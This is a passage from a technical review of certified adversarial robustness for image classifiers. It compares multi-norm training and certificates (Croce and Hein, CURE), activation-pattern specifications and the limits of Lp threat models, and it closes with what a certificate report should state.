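| MNIST, L-infinity, L1 and L2 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and movement | 91.4 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 66.2 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and movement | 71.0 | 65.7 |

The joint networks tended to resist either all the attacks on an image or none. The CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms had 65.7% accuracy under L-infinity noise and 62.5% under L1 noise. Its accuracy against the union, meaning the share of images it classified correctly under both, was 61.1%. That is close to the maximum possible given the two separate accuracies (62.5%) and far above the minimum (28.2%).

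The large loss on MNIST has another cause. Networks trained against L-infinity noise of 0.3 learned to ignore most differences between pixel values below 0.3. Slightly brightening a black pixel then has almost no effect, so gradients don't show which pixels to brighten further. One such network kept 78.1% accuracy under an L2 PGD attack but only 14.0% under an attack that does not use gradients. The joint networks developed the same weakness, so the attacks used in training failed to find their remaining mistakes.

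Tramèr and Boneh suggest extending certified defences to cover several kinds of change, but they expect the provable accuracy to be much lower.

An attacker can also mix two changes, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted movement. In tests, this reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

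For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of pixel noise gives the attacker no advantage. If one kind lowers the margin by at most a at full strength and the other by at most b, half of each lowers it by at most (a + b)/2, which never exceeds the larger of a and b. This argument fails for movement, which does not simply add something to each pixel. An attacker who can use both changes at full strength can do at least as much damage as one who must split the strength between them.

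### Certificates for several norms at once

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derive a guarantee for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1 from certificates for just two, L1 and L-infinity. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where its scores are linear functions of the pixels, so the boundary between two classes is flat within each region. A flat boundary that misses both the L1 ball and the L-infinity ball also misses any straight line segment from one ball to the other. If both balls lie in one region, the guarantee therefore extends to all points on these segments, which form the convex hull of the two balls.

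The extra points make a large difference. If the L1 radius ε₁ is a whole multiple of the L-infinity radius ε∞, the hull contains an L2 ball of radius

√(ε₁ε∞).

On MNIST, with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, this radius is about 0.32. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two original balls has a radius of about 0.105.

Croce and Hein trained networks with a penalty that pushes region and class boundaries away from each training image in both norms. They then used existing verifiers to certify the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

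| Dataset | L1 radius | L2 radius | L-infinity radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 97.0% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 81.4% | 47.1% |
| German traffic signs | 3 | 0.2 | 4/255 | 84.0% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2/255 | 53.0% | 35.4% |

The other training methods compared reached certified accuracy of at most 2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.1% on traffic signs. These figures are low partly because of the verifiers' limits. An MNIST network with ordinary L-infinity adversarial training kept 95.3% accuracy under attacks in all three norms, but its certified accuracy against the union of the three was zero.

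*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, a training method that aims for larger radii. For each training image, CURE searches for a damaging change in the L2 ball and another in the L-infinity ball. It draws a small box around each result, passes both boxes through the network with interval bound propagation, and trains on the worse outcome. An extra loss term keeps the bounds for the two norms similar on images that the network already certifies, so that improving robustness in one norm does not reduce it in the other.

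The table gives certified accuracies in percent. The L-infinity, L2 and L1 radii are 0.3, 1 and 2 on MNIST, and 8/255, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned version starts from a network already trained for L-infinity.

| Dataset and training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity only | 98.7 | 92.1 | 69.6 | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| MNIST, L2 only | 99.4 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
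| MNIST, CURE from scratch | 98.0 | 89.4 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE fine-tuned | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The figures that the paper's abstract gives for union robustness, 32.0% for MNIST and 25.8% for CIFAR-10, are gains in percentage points over L-infinity training. The CIFAR-10 network with the best union robustness has about half the ordinary accuracy of the network trained for L2 alone.

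Certifying against more norms still does not cover movement in the image. Even shifting a black-and-white edge by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image produces an L1 change of 96, far beyond all the radii in both tables. A union certificate also does not cover an attacker who makes the largest permitted L2 change and then adds the largest permitted L-infinity change.

Jiang and colleagues used separate verifiers to test whether training for several norms also helps with other kinds of change. One test on CIFAR-10 combined scaling of up to 1%, rotation of up to 1°, a contrast change of up to 1% and a brightness change of up to 0.001. The verifier certified 23.3% of images for the L-infinity network and between 23.3% and 28.2% for the CURE networks. These certificates cover a combination of changes, but the ranges are tiny, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step. For rotation alone, of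 up to 10°, the L2 network had the highest certified share, at 36.6%.

The results for patches are also mixed. Jiang and colleagues report that, against 2 by 2 patches on CIFAR-10, CURE certified 16 percentage points more images than single-norm networks, which certified none. But two simpler versions of CURE, which also train on both norms, certified only 0.1% and 0.2% of images. The gain must therefore depend on details of the training, not just the number of norms.

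### Patterns of neuron activity instead of balls

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that certified balls cover almost none of the images a classifier will be given. The largest L-infinity radius for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition VNN-COMP was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit are much further apart than that. Even if a verifier certified every training image at this radius, the balls would contain none of the test images.

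A user can instead certify each new image when it arrives, but the certificate does not show whether the answer is right. To cover most of a class in advance, Geng and colleagues build a specification from the network's neurons. A ReLU neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Images of the same class tend to switch many of the same neurons on and off.

1. Pass all training images of one class through the network and record which neurons are on.
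2. Choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. Require a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. Ignore the other neurons.
3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives the intended answer for every possible input that follows this pattern.

Suppose one neuron is on for all 100 training images, a second for 99, a third for 60 and a fourth for only 1. With δ = 0.99, the pattern requires the first two to be on and the fourth to be off. With δ = 1, it requires only the first to be on. Lowering δ adds requirements, so fewer images follow the pattern.

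The table adds up Geng and colleagues' counts for the ten MNIST digits. The test set has 10,000 images.

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit one at δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a one, with no limit on distance. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of ones, which is the 84% given in the paper's abstract. At the same threshold, the researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

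Geng and colleagues also tried certifying only the part of an L-infinity ball that follows a pattern. They used seven MNIST inputs with known network failures in small balls around them. With δ = 0.99, they succeeded for six of the seven inputs at a radius of 0.3. The failures are still in the ball, but the certificate doesn't cover them because they break the pattern, and an attacker doesn't have to follow the pattern. To benefit from the proof, a system would have to reject every input that breaks the pattern, including about 22% of ordinary test digits.

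The method selects training images by their dataset labels and derives the pattern from the network's own neurons. The verifier then proves only that the network classifies every input matching the pattern as a 1. Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a "candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1", but nobody checks whether people would call all these inputs ones.

In the two-number model from the discussion of over-robust classifiers, a classifier that uses only the misleading number x₂ could have a neuron that is on whenever x₂ is positive. This neuron would give a perfect pattern. A verifier could prove that every input with the neuron on gets the answer "positive", including (−0.1, 1), whose true label is negative.

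Geng and colleagues suggest that some digits that follow the wrong pattern have doubtful dataset labels, because these digits also look ambiguous to people. That may be true, but they did not test it with participants. Scale is another obstacle. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few required neurons as possible, because these cover more inputs. However, it reports that formally verifying its estimated minimal patterns is still impractical.

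### The minimum-requirement argument

Mangal and colleagues argue that Lp robustness is a minimum requirement because a change that means nothing to people should not affect a network's answer. If it does, they say, the network relies on features irrelevant to the class, much as a network might recognise dogs by their tennis balls.

They also call Lp robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness, because researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and limit the angle as they would limit the change to a pixel. This is a good reason to study Lp methods, and many of the wider certificates reuse them. But a certificate for the angle requires a new proof, which a pixel certificate does not supply.

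Mangal and colleagues also list side benefits, including better transfer to new tasks, more interpretable predictions and more robustness to unfamiliar data. These benefits come from how a network is trained, so a user would have to measure them separately. The smoothed classifiers did poorly in fog, which shows that the benefits are not automatic.

Their last argument is that certificates end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. This is true inside the certified ball, but the cycle continues with attacks that go outside it, such as rotations, stickers and spoofed certificates.

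The opposing concern, which Mangal and colleagues trace to Gilmer and colleagues (2018) among others, is that a norm ball does not describe what real attackers can do. This threat model is too weak because it excludes large changes that an attacker could easily make, and too strong because it lets the attacker alter every pixel, which requires complete control of the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can make a large change to a few pixels but cannot add precise noise to the rest.

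The tests by Wu and colleagues support this concern. So do the physical attacks that Mangal and colleagues cite as security threats, such as those using eyeglasses, printed T-shirts and stickers on stop signs.

A minimum requirement must also be one that a correct classifier can meet. Mangal and colleagues write that a model should not have to keep its answer when a change alters the meaning of the input, so their claim depends on the radius. At L-infinity radii of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, people gave new labels to some of the hand-altered digits, so a certified classifier must give wrong answers to meet the requirement.

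Multi-norm certificates have the same problem. CURE certifies 89.4% of MNIST digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, but the experiments with hand-altered digits suggest that a classifier that always agrees with people could reach at most 74%. Croce and Hein use a smaller radius of 0.1, where those experiments provide no evidence that labels change.

A certificate that covers a sequence of changes can also cover images whose correct label has changed, even if neither change alone would alter it. Suppose an attacker may halve the brightness of a handwritten digit one and then change each pixel by up to 0.3. If the stroke starts at a brightness of 1, dimming alone leaves a faint one. Pixel changes alone can add the bar of a seven at a brightness of 0.3, but the stem stays at 0.7 or brighter. Together, the two changes can give both the stem and the bar a brightness of 0.3, which most people would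 probably read as a faint seven.

The minimum-requirement claim is therefore sound if people's labels stay the same within the radius and the attacker can alter the pixels in this way. People's labels appear to stay the same within current L2 radii on ImageNet. They can change within an L-infinity radius of 0.4 on MNIST, and an attacker with only a sticker cannot make the required pixel changes.

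### What a certificate report should state

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) gives a detailed threat model for a classifier that detects attacks in network traffic records. Li adds smoothing noise only to the 14 to 27 features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and ports. The certificate excludes features that depend on the remote server or on longer patterns of behaviour.

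Li also warns that the result is an L2 certificate and not a full L-infinity one. Li calculates that with 14 features, covering every L-infinity change of up to 0.05 takes an L2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. On two of the three datasets, 55–100% of the samples reached the required radius.

Some of the controllable features are flags with a value of 0 or 1, so switching one is a change of size 1. The median certified radii are about 0.45 to 0.96, so a typical certificate does not cover an attacker who switches a single flag, an important consequence that this report leaves out. Li treats the small radius as a sign that the certificate is conservative, because no permitted change can switch a flag, but a real attacker can switch one.

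A complete report would list the changes that the certified radius excludes and give the results of a test in which people label images perturbed within that radius, like the one proposed earlier for CIFAR-10. Participants should also label unmodified images for comparison. The table gives such a report for the fine-tuned CURE network on CIFAR-10.

| Item | What to state | CURE fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 |
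|---|---|---|
| Norm or set of changes | Whether the proof covers each change separately, any one of them, or several in a row | Any one of L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise |
| Radius and certified accuracy | The size of the change in familiar units, and the share of images certified against the whole set | 8/255, 0.5 and 1, or eight brightness steps for L-infinity; 29.3% of images |
| Excluded changes | Realistic changes outside the set, with their sizes | A one-pixel shift of an edge (L2 size up to 9.8), large patches, and two kinds of noise in a row at full strength |
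| Human check inside the ball | The search method, the numbers of images and participants, and the share of changed labels | None reported; for another network, raters gave a new label to about 280 of 10,000 images at 8/255 |
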